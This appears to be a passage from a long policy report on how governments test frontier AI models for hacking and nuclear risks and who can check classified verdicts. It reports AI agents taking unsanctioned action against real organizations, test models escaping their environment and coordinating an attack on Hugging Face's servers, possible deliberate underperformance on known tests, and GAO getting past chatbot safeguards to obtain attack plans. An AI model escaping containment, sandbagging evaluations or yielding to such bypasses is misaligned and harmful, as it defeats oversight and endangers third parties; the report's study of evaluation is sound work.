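Britain, by contrast, publishes such results, often for the same American models. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for attack exercises. This one imitates a company's network, with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

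The institute also published three reasons to discount its result: it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake had given the models more initial access than intended. All three made the attack easier, so readers know that the result overstates what an ordinary user could do to a well-guarded company. The success rate without the set-up mistake is unknown, but outsiders know to ask about it. If the same test had been part of the American classified benchmark, the public might have learned only that the model was above a threshold, or nothing at all.

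UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is another example. It covers two years of tests, starting in November 2023. The institute has also published an account of its failure during a cyber evaluation, in which AI agents took what UK AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations.

Funding explains part of the contrast. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Distance from intelligence agencies doesn't explain it, since a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, became the British institute's interim director in 2025. Transformer also noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may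 have found none, or it may have found some that neither the government nor the companies published.

The British institute's report is good evidence that a government can publish success rates, costs and errors for the most capable hacking models. It isn't evidence that the NSA could publish its own questions, because a network that the institute invented for testing contains no state secrets, while the NSA's benchmark may draw on what American spies can do or on flaws in real systems. The institute presumably holds some results back too.

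### Whether publication helps attackers

The strongest reason for keeping a benchmark secret is that published questions end up in training data, and a model can then score well by remembering the answers. This may explain the gap between DeepSeek's results on public and secret software tests. A developer could also train a model to fail the known questions, so that it stays below the threshold and avoids attention. Neither risk is much of a reason to hide the scores, and CAISI has published scores on PortBench for months while keeping the tasks secret.

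Scores could still guide attackers to the best model for a job. How much this matters depends on who can use the model. If it is on public sale or free to download, criminals can soon find out how good it is by trying it. If the developer has restricted it so that they can't use it, they mainly learn from a high score that the model would be worth stealing, which the company has usually advertised already. Attackers would gain more from details such as a method that worked against a particular system, or a flaw that nobody has patched yet. A flaw needs to stay secret for as long as it takes to fix, which is an argument for delaying publication.

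Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. Publishing it would show foreign governments what the NSA considers difficult, which would reveal something about the agency's own abilities. But if the threshold is secret, developers can't tell whether their models are close to it without asking the agency. The NSA could also change it for a company that the administration liked or disliked, and outsiders would have no way of noticing.

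The British experience suggests that publishing bad news about companies is less likely to drive them out of a voluntary scheme than some officials may fear. OpenAI itself rates the hacking ability of both Astra models as "Critical", and the institute's findings support that rating.

Most people who have to defend against AI hacking have no security clearance. The June order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better security tools. A hospital's IT manager who learns that a model can take over a hardened network for $168 has a reason to upgrade security sooner. If that finding is in a classified assessment, she can't learn of it unless someone turns it into a public warning.

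Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes. CAISI disclosed that both Chinese and American models tend to score lower on its version of SWE-Bench Verified than on other evaluators' versions, and that leaving out a particular instruction lowered scores on its mathematics tests by 5 to 10%. A rival laboratory can rerun those tests and dispute the settings. A wrong setting in a classified test could cause an equally large error, but only a few people with clearance could find it.

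The current compromise introduces its own bias, because the government publishes detailed accounts of weaknesses in Chinese models and includes American models mostly for comparison. Each report may be accurate, and the one on GLM-5.2 credited it as probably the most capable open model of its day. But a reader who relied on these reports would know how often a jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's models in 2025 and have no comparable federal report on the strongest American models of late 2026.

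As a middle course, the government could keep the questions, the attack methods and perhaps the threshold classified, but publish the model's version, the test dates, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts and a rounded overall result. CAISI and the British institute have both published most of this for their hacking evaluations. For its nuclear evaluations, NNSA could start by publishing the dates and the model's name.

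## Who inside government can check a classified verdict

When the government keeps a test secret, only people with access to the secret can look for mistakes in it. Several official bodies have such people, but the value of their approval depends on which of three questions they answered:

- Did the testers run the test as they described it?
- Was the test good enough to find a dangerous ability?
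- Does the public sentence match the secret report?

A verdict can pass one check and fail another. Suppose NNSA accurately reports that it asked a model 200 questions, but an undergraduate could have looked up all the answers. An auditor would find the paperwork in order, but a weapon designer would see that the result was worthless. Or suppose the questions were excellent and the classified report found that the model gave no serious help "without tools", but the company left those two words out of its system card. Only someone who compared the report with the system card would notice the omission.

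That comparison is by far the easiest check. It takes one cleared person, two documents and perhaps an afternoon, and the person doesn't need to know how to build a nuclear weapon. The possible checkers for a nuclear evaluation compare roughly as follows.

| Checker | Run as described? | Good enough? | Sentence matches? | Independent of NNSA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second weapons laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it sees the first report | No |
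| Other agencies on the taskforce | Partly | On AI methods, probably not on bomb design | Yes, if they see the report | Partly |
| Energy Department's inspector general | Yes | Only with borrowed experts | Yes | Mostly |
| Government Accountability Office | Yes, if NNSA cooperates | Only with borrowed experts | Yes | Yes |
| Congressional committees | In principle | Only with borrowed experts | Yes | Yes |
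| Classification reviewers | No | No | No, but they can allow a fuller sentence | No |

### Repeating the test

Livermore and Los Alamos already review each other's warhead designs, and US law requires each weapons laboratory's director to have a team of experts challenge the yearly assessment of the stockpile. A second laboratory could check the first's evaluation of an AI model in a similar way. Its staff would need the same version of the model, and they would write and grade their own questions before seeing the first laboratory's results.

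How much this would help depends on whether the two laboratories make the same mistakes. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and passes a test with a 60% detection rate, the chance falls to 4.5%. If it also passes an equally good test at a second laboratory, the chance falls to 1.9%, provided the two laboratories' mistakes are unrelated, which they probably aren't. The first laboratory misses 40 of every 100 dangerous models. If the second misses 30 of those 40, because its staff had the same training and worry about the same steps, the chance after both passes is 3.6%.

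Repeating a test can also help estimate how many dangerous answers both laboratories missed. Suppose the first laboratory finds 20 and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second found half of the first's 20, so if it also found half of all the dangerous answers, there are about 30 in total. Together the laboratories found 25, so both missed about five. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate will be too low if both laboratories tend to miss the same answers, but it still provides more information than a single test.

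Both laboratories would depend on NNSA, which funds them and grades their contractors every year. No repeat of a classified AI evaluation is publicly known, but one may well have taken place, since its report would also be classified.

The other agencies on the interagency taskforce are further from NNSA. CAISI, which chairs the taskforce, knows a lot about eliciting a model's abilities, and its staff could judge whether NNSA had given the model enough attempts and tools, but presumably few of them could tell a good bomb design from a bad one. CAISI's predecessor was supposed to receive the other agencies' results, but taskforce members do some of the work together, so in some cases they would be reviewing their own work. Whether any member has formally reviewed another's classified test is not public.

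### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the NSA each have an inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal right to the agency's records and a duty to report to both Congress and the agency's head. Most of their staff are auditors, investigators and lawyers, who would be good at comparing a test plan with the computer logs, or a system card with a classified report. They would need help from weapon designers to judge the test questions, and most weapon designers work for NNSA's laboratories.

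The departments of Defense, the Treasury and Homeland Security are building the classified benchmark for hacking tests, and the law lets each secretary stop the department's inspector general from pursuing certain intelligence and national security matters. Congress receives notice when a secretary does so. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of the Energy and Defense departments, along with more than a dozen others, and their successors are presumably aware that they could be dismissed too. It is unclear whether any inspector general has examined a classified AI evaluation, but the Homeland Security inspector general's 2020 review of cyber threat sharing shows that such an office can publicly criticize a partly classified programme.

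The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, is more independent, because only Congress can remove its head. Its staff include people with security clearances, and it regularly audits NNSA's warhead programmes. It can sue an agency for records, except those on activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. That exception might cover a benchmark based on what NSA hackers do abroad, but it does not obviously cover a test of an American company's model.

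In practice, agencies can leave GAO's questions unanswered. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) describes an 18-month audit of how six agencies protected their data from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. Two of the six did not respond when GAO asked which systems the team could use. The other four gave partial information, and GAO could not determine how much access the team had. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. The presidential order that created the team gave it access to unclassified records. Getting the transcripts of a Secret nuclear test would probably be no easier.

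Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy criticizes the June 2026 order on hacking tests for giving GAO no role and requiring no unclassified summary for Congress (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). She is right about the summary, which would be easy to add. The missing role matters less, because GAO's powers come from statute and a request from Congress is enough to start an audit. In March 2026, Pfluger (2026) wrote to GAO on behalf of a group of House members to ask how AI has changed what terrorists can do, and how law enforcement and intelligence agencies work with technology companies to limit it. Members could just as easily ask GAO whether NNSA has ever measured the detection rate of its tests.

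### The committees in Congress

Members of Congress can see classified information by virtue of their office, but their staff need clearances. The armed services committees authorize spending by NNSA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA's spying, and the law requires the President to keep them "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. Either kind of committee could ask for a full test report and compare it with the public statement. But each committee has only a few dozen staff to cover its whole field, and they are more likely to get a briefing from the testers than to read the transcripts themselves.

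There is little public record of their work on AI tests. A Senate Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, in March 2025. Ted Budd, who later asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research, was on the full committee at the time. Senator Warner's disputed remark about Mythos and the government's classified systems shows that the NSA had told at least one member about a secret result. A senator who had read the report would have been harder to correct than one repeating what the head of the agency had said.

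The Senate Intelligence Committee has answered the third question, whether the public account matched the secret one, about the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. Its staff spent years reading more than six million pages of agency records. In 2014 the committee published a summary, which concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate accounts of how well its methods worked. Checking a single sentence about an AI model would take a tiny fraction of that effort. The committee also had to negotiate with the executive branch for months over what the public could read, and it would probably face the same argument over an AI verdict.

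### Officials who review secrecy

For most secrets, a person who has lost an appeal inside an agency can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which can decide that the agency has classified too much. Its members come from several departments, including Defense. The panel has often released material that an agency wanted to withhold, though an appeal can take years. It would be the natural place to seek the release of a hacking test's date or rounded score.

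It has no power over Restricted Data. The Energy Department's own Office of Classification decides appeals over nuclear tests, so unless there is a lawsuit, the appeal stays within the department that ran the test. The reviewers there are experts in what is already public and what would help a weapons programme. They would see the disputed document, but they have no reason to ask whether the test was any good, and none of their rulings on an AI evaluation, if there are any, is publicly known. They could still improve a verdict by letting the company publish more of it.

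### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

For hacking tests, the doubts about independence concern the NSA. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026, argues that letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it weakens the credibility of the whole scheme.

Her remedy is to have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are research organizations that a university or a non-profit company runs for the government under a long-term agreement. Liu names four:

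- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

An assessor would work between the developer and the agencies, and the agencies would keep the final decision. The arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme under which outside assessors examine a cloud service before an agency approves it. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

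The time could be harder to find than the money. Even if a developer gave the full 30 days of access, an assessor who started after the NSA would have only nine days if the NSA needed three weeks. The two could work in parallel, but then the assessor would be testing the model and could not also review the NSA's work.

The centres are clearly independent of AI developers. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. That matters in the wider market for AI testing, where safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). But Liu's objection was that one agency had too much power, and nobody had accused the NSA of taking developers' money.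 Her candidates are weaker on the question of power because all four depend on the Defense Department. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, so researchers there who disputed a verdict would be telling their main customer that it had made a mistake.

Nuclear-related tests of AI models give a further reason for caution. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia are also federally funded research centres, sponsored by the Energy Department, and they are already involved in these tests. Their involvement does not make outsiders any better able to check the verdict.

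The proposal would still be an improvement. An expert who has to sign a written assessment may catch a faulty setting that the NSA's own team overlooked, and most errors are probably of that kind rather than deliberate. The proposal would work better with an assessor outside the Defense Department. NIST, for example, sponsors a research centre for cybersecurity, although MITRE runs that one too. The agencies could also publish how often they overrule the assessor, which would reveal nothing about hacking.

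### GAO's own test of chatbots

GAO recently showed that an official watchdog can test AI models without going through the agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, describes covert tests of the four AI platforms most used as of April 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO did not tell the developers beforehand. Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had requested the study.

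GAO worked with experts to choose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned each platform a scenario and a letter, and has not revealed which letter belongs to which company. At some point, every platform refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. GAO got past these safeguards each time with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

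| Platform | Method | Suggested target | Suggested timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific hotel | Exact date and time |
| B | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific convention centre | Exact date and time |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific substations | None |
| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific substations | A season of the year |

GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged all four sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. One of the experts was a bomb squad commander in a large city's fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO concedes in its online summary of *Artificial Intelligence* that the information wasn't new. The platforms turned it into viable plans within hours, where GAO thinks a person would have needed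 weeks or months.

That last comparison is the weakest part. GAO's published findings include no control group working without AI, like the one in Anthropic's biology trials, so they don't measure uplift. GAO also ran the experiment only once per platform, so its results don't show how often an attacker would succeed. Readers can't rank the companies either, because GAO tested two platforms on one scenario and two on the other. In its reply to GAO, Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring.

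One of the companies also went through the prompts with GAO. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who led the work, recalls that the company sorted more than 300 prompts into rough thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and replies that steered the user towards something less dangerous. Walsh replied that GAO had still got what it was after. Both may be right, because a safeguard can work on nearly every prompt and still not stop an attacker who only needs it to fail a few times. GAO and the company could discuss the results this way because both could look at the same transcripts, which Anthropic and NNSA cannot do.

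GAO also published the names of the products, the season of the test, the method and the result, while withholding the prompts and technical details. NNSA has not published that much about any test of a Claude model.

None of this shows whether a classified verdict is correct. GAO tested commercial products with their safeguards on, and asked about ordinary explosives, drones and guns. NNSA tests whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon, possibly after the testers have removed its safeguards. A model could therefore pass one agency's test and fail the other's without either agency having made a mistake. GAO also didn't audit a government test. It could pose as a terrorist because anyone can open an account and a fire department knows about bombs. To repeat NNSA's test, it would need weapon designers, a secure facility and the developer's consent to put the model there, and it would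 have to get most of these from NNSA or with NNSA's help.

GAO's other recent work on AI also draws on open sources. The summary of GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists two recent attacks, both taken from industry reporting.

### When the tester is also a customer or an opponent

Even a skilled tester may have reasons to prefer one answer. The government both tests and buys AI models, and it is trying to buy more. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum called for closer partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). By August, Tucker reported that the large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts while they worked with the White House on safety measures. The same month, DiMolfetta reported that a top NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models.

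A government customer has some good reasons to test a model carefully, since it will suffer if the model is dangerous. But an official who has promised the armed forces a new model by spring will not welcome a finding that delays it. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it would like to use a model with an alarming score, and it may prefer that nobody else learns how good the model is. Matthew Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raises a related worry about government use of AI for surveillance, arguing that secrecy keeps lawmakers as well as the public from knowing when the models make mistakes.

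With Anthropic, the interest is the opposite. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted in a social media post, quoted by Hickok, that his department had "kicked" the company out of its building "forever". The department and Anthropic have been fighting in court over the department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. If the director of the NSA, which is part of the department, finds that an Anthropic model is above the secret threshold, the company's lawyers may suspect revenge. Competitors of a favoured supplier may likewise suspect favouritism if he finds that its model is not above the threshold. No public evidence shows that anyone has distorted a verdict for either reason, but such suspicions are very hard to refute when the threshold is classified.

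An auditor could do much of this checking without knowing how to hack. She would need a list of the models the NSA had tested, their scores, the threshold on each date and the decision in each case. If two companies' models had the same score and only one became a covered frontier model, she would ask why. She would also need the rules the agencies were supposed to follow, which are in the unpublished framework. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unknown in October who had access to that framework.

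## What people without a clearance can check

Anyone can test a public AI model, read what the law requires its developer to disclose, or ask the government for records. These checks sometimes give good reasons to doubt a public verdict, but they can't confirm one because the government doesn't release the evidence behind it.

### Testing a model with open material

One of the largest trials of AI uplift for weapons of mass destruction used no secret material. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 people with little or no relevant training planned attacks, some with help from an unreleased model. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon and the model was presumably Amazon's, so the trial wasn't independent. But an outsider with enough money could copy the method.

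Each participant planned for one type of weapon. One group had only an ordinary search engine, and a second used the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with its help on the second day. This let the researchers measure help with writing a plan separately from help with improving one. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones the model had contributed to.

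The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The model had to raise scores on at least one measure by at least 10% of the scale, and by more than chance would explain, for both new and revised plans.

| Weapon type | Material uplift | Model's instructions rated expert-level or better | Experts' lowest average estimate of successful delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
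| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

After the radiological result, the developer retrained the model and updated its content filter, and the model passed a retest. Readers can also check some of the sums. The published group sizes add up to 531 people, not 527. The discrepancy is trivial, but people without a clearance could not have found it in a classified report.

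Participants in the nuclear trial played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to obtain nuclear material and take it across a border. None of them had to design a weapon, so the model could have been a great deal of help to a weapon designer without the trial showing it. The nuclear groups had about 45 people each. By a standard calculation, a trial with groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, and the researchers' correction for testing many measures at once raises that minimum. The trial could therefore have missed modest help to smugglers.

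The Frontier Model Forum also avoided weapon design in its nuclear research, published in January 2026. It held its workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and limited them to theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities, because these subjects require less classified knowledge. The experts worried that a model could identify a facility's weak points by combining scattered public data, refine an attack plan, or write messages that deceive staff. The Forum published no model tests or scores, and it lists evaluations that use no sensitive information as possible future work.

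It also suggested that stronger protection at nuclear sites may matter more than testing models, because a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting the material, not the knowledge. That argument is reasonable for a terrorist group but weaker for a government that has a reactor and lacks a working weapon design, which is one of the cases where NNSA's secret knowledge matters most. OpenAI's unclassified questions for o1 came closer to weapon design, but they mainly tested physics.

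### Why a high score tells outsiders more than a low one

One convincing case of a model giving serious help can refute the claim that it gives none. A failure to get such help is weaker evidence for the claim, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. It is especially weak when outsiders test the released version, whose safeguards may block a request that the model could have answered.

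Suppose that NNSA has cleared a model using a test with a 60% detection rate, so that a reader who began at 10% now puts the chance of danger at 4.5%. An outsider then gives the model a hard task based on open material but close to weapons work. A harmless model completes it 5% of the time. A dangerous one completes it 80% of the time without safeguards, but only 20% of the time with them. If the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, the reader's new estimates are:

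| Version tested | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| Released, with safeguards | 3.8% | 16% |
| Without safeguards | 1.0% | 43% |

When safeguards are on, the estimate hardly changes if the model fails the test, but more than triples if it succeeds. The inputs are invented, but the pattern holds as long as safeguards often hide what a dangerous model can do.

The task has to be hard, because almost any leading model can now pass an ordinary physics exam.

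Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list further problems with testing only the released product. Limits on how fast a customer can send requests may leave too few answers for reliable statistics, and any harm may already have begun by the time outsiders can test. They say evaluators can better estimate the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities if they can turn off the surrounding filters and use a version that doesn't refuse. NNSA may have had such a version. If so, an outsider who gets a refusal from the public product has tested a different system from the one the verdict is about.

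Outsiders can remove the safeguards from freely downloadable models themselves, but for the leading American models they need the developer's help or a jailbreak. GAO got past the safeguards of four commercial products using only common techniques. If an outsider did the same to get a nuclear weapon design, a more convincing design would be riskier to publish as proof, because it would be more likely to count as Restricted Data.

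### What California requires

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the framework must also cover risks from a company's internal use of its own models. With a new model, these developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose the role of outside evaluators. A system card can meet these requirements, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

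The Act counts expert-level help with nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk, so a large developer's framework must address it. Whether the developer must report an NNSA test is less clear. The reporting duty covers assessments made under the developer's own framework, and a company could argue that a government test isn't one. Even if the duty applies, the Act requires only a summary and doesn't specify how detailed it must be.

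Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than omitting a subject without comment. The public has no right to read the unredacted version, though the state's attorney general, who enforces the Act, could presumably demand it in an investigation. For a classified nuclear test, even the unredacted version would contain only the high-level summary that NNSA had given the company.

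The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knowingly misreported a bad result could be fined. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that accurately repeated a misleading government summary would probably not be fined.

California officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or less if lives are in immediate danger. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the office or the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't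 obtain them through a records request.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and includes nuclear weapons among the risks that a developer must assess. A company that has signed the chapter must therefore still consider nuclear risks, even if it has dropped its own nuclear threshold.

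Signatories file a report on each such model with the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises them, by the time the model goes on the market. They include reports from independent evaluators as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or explain why they used none. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

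The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. European officials can therefore read trade secrets that Californians can't, but an American company would still have to remove US classified information. If the company wrote only that NNSA had found no serious concern, the AI Office would have to rely on that statement like everyone else.

Under the code, outside evaluators should also have "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They add that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice, so a developer and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had provided it.

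### Asking the government for records

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Four exemptions matter most for AI tests:

- **Exemption 1** covers properly classified information.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another law keeps secret. The Atomic Energy Act is such a law, so agencies use this exemption for Restricted Data.
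- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as a company's customer list.
- **Exemption 5** covers privileged government documents, including legal advice and discussions before a decision.

An agency can claim several exemptions for the same page. The Department of Justice (2025) summarizes a case in which a judge asked essentially the same question under Exemptions 1 and 3, which was whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. The NSA could probably claim both exemptions for its classified hacking benchmark, and a requester would have to defeat both.

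The law formally favours people who request records. Judges review a refusal afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and expect the agency to justify withholding, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explains in an opinion. In national security cases, however, judges usually give a lot of weight to an agency's explanation of the harm disclosure would cause.

Delay is a more ordinary obstacle to getting records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took 171 days on average to answer a simple one. If records about an AI model took that long to arrive, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

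### The Protect Democracy case

On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the White House's unpublished framework for testing models before release. It also asked for the names of the participating companies, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the scheme. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to explain how much of any withheld document was secret and where the secret parts were.

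Protect Democracy sued on September 1, after the agencies produced no documents. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group stressed that it did not want classified information, including the benchmark or the threshold for covered frontier models. It also quoted an unnamed White House official who reportedly said in August that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone". The group asked the court to order the agencies to finish their search by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30, with a list justifying anything they withheld.

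The two sides reached an agreement in September, as The Information reported, and the group narrowed its request. On October 30, the National Cyber Director's office replied for all four agencies that they were withholding every one of the 30 records they had found. It claimed that they could not release even part of any record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what was on the list:

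| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Exemption 1 claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Forlini (2026) also reports, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4. If it was already classified, everyone there should have had a clearance. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow even after a request arrives, but only if a senior official takes responsibility for the decision. A judge could ask when that happened. The level of classification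 is also unclear, because the letter's warning of "grave damage to national security" doesn't quite match the standard for either Top Secret or Secret.

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. It isn't obvious why the law would cover seven pages of procedure that the government wrote itself. The Exemption 5 claim also has a weakness, because the protection for internal deliberation does not normally extend to a final policy, and the framework was reportedly complete the day after the date on the document. But the government also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents.

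The claim about commercial information looks stronger. The government said it took the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which companies have reasons to protect. That could justify blacking out the names, but it is a weaker reason to withhold all 46 pages.

As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims. A judge could read the documents in private and order the release of some passages. Even if Protect Democracy won everything it asked for, it would get the rules for testing but no results, because it deliberately did not ask for them. The public could then check whether the government had followed its own procedure, but not whether the verdict on a model was right.

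The refusal was still informative, because the list included the framework's title, date and length. A requester could likewise ask NNSA for the reports on its tests of Claude. A list of withheld reports might show how many tests NNSA ran and when, which the system cards omit. Agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists, but NNSA would find that harder to justify because its testing partnership with Anthropic is already public.

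### What an evaluator needs to confirm a result

Independent evaluators can do much more when a company cooperates. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy, the groups used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board, and found that some 700 had joined the attack. They could not have done this with only a summary score. They published their analysis about six weeks after the incident, on the same day as OpenAI's report.

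Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for describing what an evaluator receives:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers, possibly with filters off | Basic statements about the results, such as yes or no answers |
| AL2 | Also train the model further and see some of its internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error |
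| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings and filters | Full reports, thresholds and transcripts |

METR once received AL1 information when OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A public verdict on a classified test is similar, but readers may have no outside finding to compare it with. An evaluator with AL2 information could judge whether the test was large enough to support the verdict. To catch a grading mistake, the evaluator would need the transcripts at AL3 and enough expertise to understand them, which for bomb design requires a clearance.

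More access also carries risks for the developer. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a version without safeguards, and a longer evaluation takes up staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures such as monitored access, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. But if a confidentiality agreement lets an evaluator read everything and publish only one approved sentence, the public has to trust the evaluator much as it now trusts NNSA.

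The secrecy of NNSA's tests limits the information in the last column of the table much more than it limits access to the model. A company's model does not become classified when NNSA tests a copy, so Anthropic could give outside physicists the same version NNSA tested, without safeguards, for 20 business days and let them publish how it did on hard problems from the open literature. The physicists wouldn't learn NNSA's questions or the model's score on them.

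## Methods for checking a result without revealing it

A tester can let other people check parts of a secret result without declassifying it. Some methods need only a form or a few lines of code, while others need special chips, or mathematical proofs that take far more computing than the test itself. Most help show that the tester reported honestly. Only one, the blind proficiency test, measures whether the original test could have caught a dangerous model.

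### A reporting template

The easiest improvement is a standard form. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, listed 28 items that a system card should cover when reporting a chemical or biological test. They revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A reader can grade a card by giving each item one point, half a point or none. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the list to three system cards published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

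STREAM is for tests with fixed questions, and red teaming would need some different items. Most of STREAM's items would still suit an AI evaluation on nuclear topics. The table sorts them by whether a classification reviewer could plausibly release the information. This sorting is a guess, not an official ruling.

| Group of items | Could plausibly be public | Probably secret |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The general kind of attacker, and the overall score that would rule the danger in or out | The steps of bomb-making tested, and a sample question and answer |
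| Questions and grading | Number and format of questions, who checked the answer key, number and background of graders, whether they graded blind, how often they agreed, any AI model used for grading | The answer key, the detailed grading rules and the instructions to an AI grader |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, safeguards on or off, extra training, attempts allowed | The prompts and follow-up questions |
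| Model's performance | A rounded overall score, its margin of error, the number of runs | Scores by topic, and comparisons that show which tools helped |
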